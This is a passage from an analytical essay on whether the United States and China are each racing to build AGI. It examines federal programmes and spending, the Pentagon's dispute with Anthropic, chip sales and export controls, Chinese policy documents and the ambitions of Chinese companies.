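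Money has been even harder to obtain than committees. In May 2024 a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer urged Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI, a figure that came from Schmidt's commission, but Congress did not come close. So far, nobody in Congress or the White House has publicly ordered work to begin on the programme the USCC recommended. It is too early to say the recommendation has failed, because Roosevelt took 29 months to tentatively approve the bomb after Einstein signed his letter, and the same delay after the USCC's recommendation would last until April 2027.

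### What the administration built

Trump's officials did adopt the language of a race in their AI Action Plan of July 2025. They called it *Winning the Race* and opened it by saying that the United States was racing for global dominance in AI. Many of its more than 90 actions would remove obstacles for companies, for example by speeding up permits for data centres and power lines. Others would promote exports of American AI and encourage open-weight models. Agencies would also test the most advanced models for security risks and fund research on understanding and controlling AI. The plan does not set a date for AGI or propose a government programme to build it.

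The Genesis Mission sounds much more like a national AGI project. Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order calling for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He told the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, to connect its supercomputers with decades of government scientific data. Researchers would use the resulting system to train models for science and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had to choose at least 20 problems, in fields such as fusion and new materials, and show within 270 days that the system could work on one of them. The mission's stated aim is to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

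The Genesis Mission could succeed completely without producing AGI, because an AI can design better batteries without being able to do a lawyer's job. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed agreements to take part, but continued to develop their own models separately. The mission still gives the government more experience of running large AI systems at secure sites, which would be useful if it later wanted its own AGI project.

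In its direct dealings with the leading laboratories, the Pentagon has mostly bought their products. In the summer of 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for military and office work. It requested far more, $13.4 billion for 2026, to buy and develop drones and other autonomous systems. Drone spending could grow to the scale of the Manhattan Project without bringing AGI closer.

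| Programme | Is AGI the goal? | Who directs it | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | No, leadership in AI generally | White House advisers, through many agencies | None of its own |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | No, faster science | Energy Department | About $320 million announced in December 2025 |
| Pentagon contracts with four laboratories, 2025 | No, AI agents for defence work | Pentagon sets the tasks, companies build the models | Up to $800 million in all |
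| Drones and other autonomous systems | No, weapons and vehicles | Pentagon | $13.4 billion requested for 2026 |
| AGI steering committee, 2025 law | It studies AGI | Pentagon | None for building AGI |
| Government stake in the chipmaker Intel, 2025 | No, American chip production | Intel's managers | $8.9 billion |

The figures in the table do not add up to a meaningful total, because some are requests, some are contract ceilings and one is the price of shares. None of the programmes is a government effort to build AGI.

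### How the money compares

US GDP is roughly $32 trillion in 2026. At Levin and Maas's figure of 0.4 per cent of GDP, an effort as large as the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak would now cost about $128 billion a year.

Federal spending on AI is hard to count because agencies disagree about what qualifies and public totals omit classified work. For 2024, civilian agencies requested between $2 billion and $3 billion for AI research and the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI, for a total of at most about $5 billion. Even if spending has grown fivefold since then, it would still be less than a fifth of the cost of a modern Manhattan Project.

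| Annual spending | Amount | Share of US GDP in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan or Apollo peak, scaled to the economy | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| Manhattan peak, adjusted only for inflation | About $17 billion | 0.05% |
| Federal AI requests for 2024 | At most about $5 billion | 0.02% |
| Planned capital spending by four companies in 2026 | About $725 billion | 2.3% |

The Manhattan Project spent a little under $1 billion in its most expensive year, or about $17 billion after adjusting for inflation alone. Federal spending on AI in 2024 was already more than a quarter of that. Share of GDP is a better guide to how badly a government wants something, because it reflects what the country gave up for it. But even the $17 billion went to one project with one goal, while federal AI money covers everything from crop research to intelligence software. Levin and Maas cite the F-35 fighter, whose projected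 lifetime cost averages about $16 billion a year, more than three times all known federal spending on AI in 2024.

The last row shows the investment that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026. As of that spring, it came to about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, more than five times the scaled Manhattan figure. The money comes from shareholders and customers. Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, and some of it pays for buildings abroad.

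Levin and Maas assumed that the private sector could not afford a sprint to AGI, so only a few rich states could attempt one. They suggested watching private investment for signs that AGI was within reach, and noted that no AI laboratory had yet secured even a few billion dollars a year. By that test, investors now behave as if money can buy progress. Their investment also removes one of the main reasons for a state project. A president who wants more data centres in 2026 can get hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of privately funded ones by approving permits, whereas Roosevelt had to pay for the atomic bomb because nobody else would.

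Low public spending is therefore weaker evidence that officials are indifferent to AGI than it would have been in 2020. It might mean only that companies are already paying for the development, so other evidence of officials' interest matters more.

### Secrecy, control and chips for China

If the government had begun treating AGI as its most important weapon, the laboratories would operate differently. Aschenbrenner expected researchers to work in guarded rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. In 2026 they still changed employers, and their companies sold access to models over the internet. The armed forces run commercial models on classified networks, so some uses of AI are secret, but private companies still do the research that produces the models. The administration also encouraged open-weight releases, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to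 hide the path to AGI.

The clearest test of who controls the laboratories came in February 2026, when Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his reporting rules. In the end Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

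The threat showed that officials were willing to consider compulsion, but they wanted control over how the military could use existing models and did not try to direct what Anthropic built next. Cutting off one of the country's strongest laboratories is how a powerful customer treats a supplier that has refused its terms, and would be an odd move for a government trying to gather the best researchers into one national effort.

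Chip sales are harder still to reconcile with a race to AGI. In December 2025, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and asked for a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far more powerful than the H20, and thousands of H200s together can train advanced models. Supporters of the sale argued that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American technology, and that Huawei would lose customers and the money to improve its own chips.

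That argument makes sense in a contest for market share, where the winner is the country whose products everyone uses, but much less sense if the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest, because a rival could get there first using American chips.

Other officials have tried to restrict China's access to computing power, most recently with the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on Chinese firms' use of foreign data centres. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the USCC says in its latest report that the Chinese armed forces are seeking Nvidia's best chips, and that American export controls are the main reason China remains well behind in computing power. So, unlike in the Manhattan Project, one part of the government is trying to preserve the gap while another sells chips that would narrow it.

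### Whose race it is

People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about what to call them. Some see a state-backed race carried out by companies, because the US government clears land and power lines for data centres, limits China's access to chips, buys the laboratories' products, owns part of a chipmaker and tells the public that the country must win. They think it is a mistake to look for a government laboratory, since Kuiken expected contracts with companies and Aschenbrenner expected a joint venture. A real project might therefore look much like what already exists, with more money and tighter security.

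Others see a commercial race that the state encourages. The companies raise the money, choose which models to train and decide when to release them. Most of the $725 billion would still be spent if Congress cancelled every federal AI programme. If investors withdrew, however, data centre construction would largely stop, and no federal budget could replace their money at short notice.

The second description fits better, for now. The chip sales and the treatment of Anthropic are hard to explain if the government is racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense. When the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump refused, but he did not set a faster pace or offer public money to keep anyone on schedule. The first description is more useful as a warning about how quickly that could change. Officials already have contracts with the laboratories, a law for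 directing industry and, since this autumn, early reports of what the newest models can do.

Private funding has also changed when a state project would make sense. In 1942 the American government had to commit itself years before it had a bomb, and its spending left a record for historians. If companies pay for the research, a government could wait until one of them is about to finish and then step in. It might not need a new law at first. One writer imagined a few officials visiting each laboratory, politely asking to follow its progress and mentioning that a formal inquiry would be unpleasant. This would cost almost nothing and would not appear in any budget.

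A government that wants to control AGI takes a risk by waiting. By the time a system is impressive enough to alarm everyone, several companies and countries might be close behind, too late for Washington to keep the technology to itself. Aschenbrenner wanted officials to start early for this reason. The same risk might lead a state that has not raced so far to try to do everything at once, with much less time for precautions than the Manhattan Project had.

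## Whether China is racing to AGI

The American government has not started an AGI project for China to respond to. But Chinese leaders have heard years of American talk about a race, including the USCC's call for a Manhattan Project, and have watched American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars. That could be enough to make China race, because in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a state races if it merely expects its rival to. The fourth link would hold in a weaker form if Chinese leaders had started or enlarged an AGI project because they believed the Americans were about to start one.

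### A phrase with two meanings

Much of the disagreement about China's aims comes from the phrase 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng). It is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but 通用 also means "general-purpose", so an official who writes it may mean a machine as capable as a person, or only a system like ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task.

The State Council's 2017 plan refers to "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论). The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American think tank, takes this as a sign that the Communist Party has counted AGI as part of frontier AI from the start. But the plan mentions the phrase only in passing, as a research topic.

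In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 and to build an "innovation ecosystem" for it. This was the first time China's top leaders had used the term, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from April 2025 between a believer in a Chinese race and a sceptic. A couple of months later, an article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, referred to the meeting and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI. The Party often uses such articles to show lower officials how to read a statement from the leadership, so this one is good evidence that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI rather than AGI. The meeting took place five months after the release of ChatGPT and one month after the open letter calling for a pause. ChatGPT is the likelier influence, since the leaders wanted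 more development.

The industry ministry also seems to have meant something modest by AGI. It listed AGI in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The AGI projects aimed to set up data centres with just 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. In business the term can mean even less. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a bar that used "AGI" as a buzzword, and hobbyists who associated it with Western technology and quick money.

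In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily that the world was moving from "weak AI" to "strong AI", and he called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. His article is among the best evidence that China is racing to AGI, though he runs a large research laboratory that would gain from more spending on AI.

### What leaders tell officials to do

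In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. He called AI "a strategic technology leading a new round of scientific and technological revolution" (Jamestown Foundation, *Strategic Snapshot*) but did not mention AGI.

The main national policy is AI Plus (人工智能+), which aims to spread AI through factories, laboratories, shops and public services. It appeared in the government's 2024 work report. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for new AI devices and agents to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A country could meet these adoption targets with the models it already has, so they do not measure progress towards AGI. The Party called for AI Plus again in its recommendations for the five-year plan that the legislature adopted in March 2026. The recommendations also listed "embodied" AI, which controls robots and other machines, as a future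 industry alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

On 9 October 2026 China's Communist Party and cabinet issued guidelines on advanced technology. According to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026), they promised breakthroughs in AI theory, more computing power and full implementation of AI Plus. They also warned local officials against "swarm-like" rushes into new industries and said they would hold officials responsible for major losses from blind investment. A crash programme requires a willingness to risk such losses. Vannevar Bush funded several lines of uranium research at once without knowing which would work, and an official who could be punished for losses is unlikely to do the same.

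The same guidelines also contain the best evidence that China could mobilise quickly, a promise to use a "new nationwide system" (新型举国体制) to speed up work on important products. The phrase recalls the state effort that produced China's first nuclear weapons and satellite. ChinaTalk found in early 2025 that Xi had praised that kind of mobilisation in general terms but had not applied it to AGI. The October guidelines do not apply it to AGI either, but they show that the leadership still values the method.

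VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* reports that the 19-measure guidelines leave detailed standards to government agencies and ask for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". For Chinese officials, safety includes control of political content, so stricter rules may do little to prevent a system from escaping human control. But the rules can slow companies down. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 and waited months for a licence to offer it to the public. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes officials who want AI in every part of the economy, as long as they can monitor and steer it.

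### What the money is for

China's public spending on AI looks large until it is broken down by purpose.

| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI "megaproject" | About $300 million | Dozens of small research projects |
| Third round of the state chip fund | $47 billion | Chip manufacturing |
| Bank of China programme, January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | Loans, investment and insurance for the whole AI industry |
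| Alibaba, a private company | 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) over three years | Cloud and AI data centres |

China's GDP is about 140 trillion yuan, so Levin and Maas's yardstick of 0.4 per cent of GDP would come to 560 billion yuan a year. The Bank of China programme averages 200 billion a year, includes repayable loans, and also covers robotics, new materials and low-altitude aviation. In ChinaTalk's debate, the believer replies that the bank's chairman called large models a pillar of national security and gave priority to computing centres. The sceptic answers that state banks prefer safe, mature technologies to speculative research.

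The best argument that China is not racing to AGI is how Chinese organisations use their chips. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters as large as the biggest American ones. But these chips were spread across many smaller clusters, many of them underused. A government in a hurry to build AGI could have brought the chips together. The estimate is uncertain and now two years old, but if it is roughly right, a shortage of chips does not fully explain why China had no giant cluster.

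Local governments are more willing than the central government to use the term "AGI". Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have all announced AGI initiatives that pool data and computing power, and some of their plans go beyond language models to brain-inspired systems and causal reasoning. The applications they describe are mostly in health care, city management, government services and self-driving cars.

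### Companies that say they want AGI

Several Chinese companies have said they aim to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Others were more doubtful, including Baidu's Robin Li, who said that nobody yet knew how to reach it.

Alibaba matters most because it has the money. In February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's "primary objective", as Fortune (2025) reports. In September he told a conference in Hangzhou that AGI now seemed certain and that AI would advance beyond it to superintelligence able to improve itself. ChinaTalk (2025) called this the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company. An NBC News report in October used the speech to question the common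 view that China cares only about practical applications, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025).

Wu was also selling cloud computing. TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reports that in the same speech he predicted that only five or six cloud platforms would survive worldwide and presented Alibaba's models as the Android of AI. He had earlier justified pursuing AGI by saying that wages make up half of world GDP, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. An American chief executive could have made the same commercial argument. Alibaba's plan came to about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024.

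The state has honoured these companies without adopting their goal of building AGI. Liang met the premier, Li Qiang, to discuss the government's work report for 2025, and later met Xi. In the report, the government promised wide use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers, but did not mention a project to build AGI. In January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, joined other leading developers at a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports that he wanted the government to improve the business environment and make competition fairer for small firms. If he had expected a national AGI project, he would probably have asked for a place in it.

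The companies' ambitions have grown since. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist regards AI that improves AI as "a very plain idea". He has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. This matters for the ignition argument because someone who expects AI to level off near human ability has much less reason to think coming first would bring dominance.

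### The case that there is no Chinese race

Ó hÉigeartaigh has made this case most fully. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2026 book chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and the researcher Kristy Loke set out the evidence about policy in a 2025 article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

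Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential advisers see current AI methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a large investment in a Manhattan-style project. A 2024 Party resolution on reform, which Xi helped to draft, led to a law protecting private businesses and proposed a system for overseeing AI security. They think this may be a move away from state-led innovation. In February 2025, Chinese experts also launched an association, with government support, to work with foreign AI safety institutes.

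Rendall and colleagues reach a similar but more cautious conclusion a year later. They say China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold.

There is strong evidence that China has no large public programme to build AGI, but weaker evidence about what its leaders believe. Statements in favour of cooperation are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the country ahead to slow down or share. The advisers' doubts may also fade. If the advisers think that today's methods cannot produce AGI, Levin and Maas would expect China to hold back for now and sprint once they changed their minds. One reader of ChinaTalk's debate, who had taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese AI experts, reported meeting more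 sceptics than believers, "at least for now".

### Hannas and the other routes to AGI

William Hannas, the lead analyst at CSET, thinks Western observers are looking for the wrong thing. He and his colleagues read Chinese research papers and policy documents, and have published on Chinese work towards "general" AI since at least *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022). American companies mostly try to reach AGI by building larger language models. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese scientists who doubt that this will work and want to combine such models with other methods.

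One alternative is to let AI learn by acting in the world. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that leading state-funded institutes are pursuing this approach, and that Wuhan is preparing the way for a nationwide rollout. AI systems there would help run factories, shops and laboratories and help the state supervise people, and would become more capable by learning from the data this produces. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a national move towards AI in robots, drones and vehicles, which it says has commercial aims but is also a path to AGI.

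If Hannas is right, counting chips and giant data centres measures only how closely China is following the American route. A programme based on robots and brain research might need fewer of the best chips, and anyone looking for a Chinese Stargate would miss it. China has been interested in this approach since at least March 2016, when it approved a 15-year brain research programme that favoured brain-inspired AI. The word "brain" also appears 27 times in the 2017 plan.

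Wuhan's initiative comes closer to the definition of a national AGI project than anything the American government has built, because it has state support and includes AGI among its aims. But its other aims are higher output, easier commerce and closer supervision, and any of these could justify the spending. Factory robots, for example, can be profitable even if they never lead to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would say China is racing only if it acted mainly to reach AGI before others. Hannas and his colleagues make a stronger case that Chinese institutions want AGI than that those institutions are hurrying to beat anyone. The double meaning of 通用人工智能 also makes the evidence harder to interpret, particularly in documents from cities that want to please the central government.

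Their work is also hard to reconcile with the ignition argument. Programmes that began by 2016 cannot be a response to the USCC's 2024 recommendation or to the extinction warnings. If China is racing by this other route, it probably started for its own reasons.

### Whether the work could be secret

Public documents cannot rule out a hidden project. DeepSeek discloses little about its finances because it has no outside investors, and the state could support a company like that without creating a new laboratory. Chinese military researchers also have little reason to publish their most sensitive work. An analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions, but that is a much narrower aim than AGI.

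A secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project is less plausible. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide one, and their doubt applies strongly to China because American agencies watch its chip supply closely. The project would also need many of the best researchers, and people would notice their absence from companies and conferences. The Chinese government has also encouraged companies to publish their models' weights, which gives rivals useful information. It could be letting companies release older models while they keep better ones, but that would still be a strange policy for a government trying to protect a lead.

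Smaller secret efforts are quite possible, and an outsider has almost no way to judge how likely they are. They would matter most if AGI turned out to depend more on a clever idea than on a huge budget.

### How China answers American race talk

American officials have already warned the Chinese government about the dangers of advanced AI. After a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Xi and Biden authorised talks, and a large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended said that the Chinese side dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic. This is a small but unusually direct test of the argument that alerting governments would start a race, because one government alerted its rival in person. The Chinese officials did not become visibly alarmed or eager to race. But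 they may have been hiding their interest, and officials sent abroad to negotiate may know little about what the leadership thinks.

Chinese leaders have mostly rejected the idea of a race in public. In early 2025, soon after the USCC called for a Manhattan Project, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he later offered developing countries an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform. With these offers China is certainly competing with the United States, but for users and influence.

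China's foreign ministry responded calmly when Trump began to describe American AI policy as a pursuit of superintelligence. It said that it respected the change and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The scholar Jiang Yuhao dismissed the new name in an article described by ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He argued that it does not change the technology's failure to raise productivity much outside the technology industry. He also thought that current models can handle only knowledge that people can write down, and so cannot do much of what skilled workers do. If many Chinese advisers agree with him, they will see American claims about superintelligence as marketing.

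In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi (求是), took the idea much more seriously, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article may represent only the journal's view, and it does not ask anyone to slow down. Still, it shows that the idea can be presented to the Party's readers as a danger to everyone as well as a prize. In Abraham and colleagues' model, such an article should increase how harmful people think a disaster would be.

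### Responses to export controls

American policy has plainly changed what China does about chips. The table sets the main Chinese measures beside the causes that best explain them.

| Chinese measure | Possible American trigger | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo statement on 通用人工智能, April 2023 | Open letter of March 2023 | The success of ChatGPT |
| AI Plus, from 2024 | Talk of an AGI race | Economic growth |
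| Third round of the chip fund, 2024 | Export controls of 2022 and 2023 | The controls, added to an older wish for self-reliance |
| Bank of China programme, January 2025 | The USCC's recommendation, Stargate | Support for industry in general |
| Reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200, 2026 | Relaxed export controls | Protection of Chinese chipmakers |

No public Chinese document cites an American AGI project as the reason for any of these measures. The Bank of China programme is the easiest to link to American talk of AGI, because it began two months after the USCC's recommendation and in the same month as Stargate. But ministries, banks and companies all took part in the launch, which suggests that planning began before Stargate.

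China has wanted to make its own chips since at least a 1986 national plan, and the chip fund dates from 2014. The controls made the effort more urgent. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* (2026) describes how they encourage Chinese policymakers to build a self-reliant supply chain and get more out of each chip. The controls may also have influenced research. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that enlarging models alone would not produce human-level AI, and the newspaper gives the controls as one reason Chinese researchers have looked for alternatives.

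When Washington allowed sales of the H200 chip to China, Chinese officials held back purchases, apparently to protect domestic chipmakers. A government that thought AGI was a few years away, and that the winner would dominate the loser, would buy every good chip it could get. Holding back makes sense as a response to export controls, if officials are worried about depending on an enemy for chips for twenty years. It would also make sense if they expected a long race to AGI.

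The two responses are still connected. Liu thinks fear of AGI partly motivated the American controls. If she is right, that fear has led China to build chip factories that would be very useful if its leaders later decided to race, even if American talk of a race hasn't persuaded them to do so.

### What might start a Chinese race

The writer Gwern Branwen accepts that only one side is racing, and thinks this makes the situation more dangerous. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he imagines that the United States builds AGI a year or two before China could and shows it off. Xi then realises his mistake, declares a national emergency and starts a crash programme, which can copy or steal much of the American work. Gwern asks advocates of racing what they would do with their year's lead. They could sabotage or bomb the Chinese programme, share the technology, or simply enjoy the economic growth until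 China caught up. He doubts that a real government would carry out the drastic options.

The Soviet bomb programme supports his account of what prompts a rival to act. Stalin funded a small project after reading spies' reports, and made it a top priority only after Hiroshima. Chinese leaders may also be waiting to see something work, which would explain why years of American talk about a race have had so little visible effect on China's AGI policy. If so, even an unannounced American project could start a Chinese one, but only if it succeeded or came close enough for Chinese intelligence to notice.
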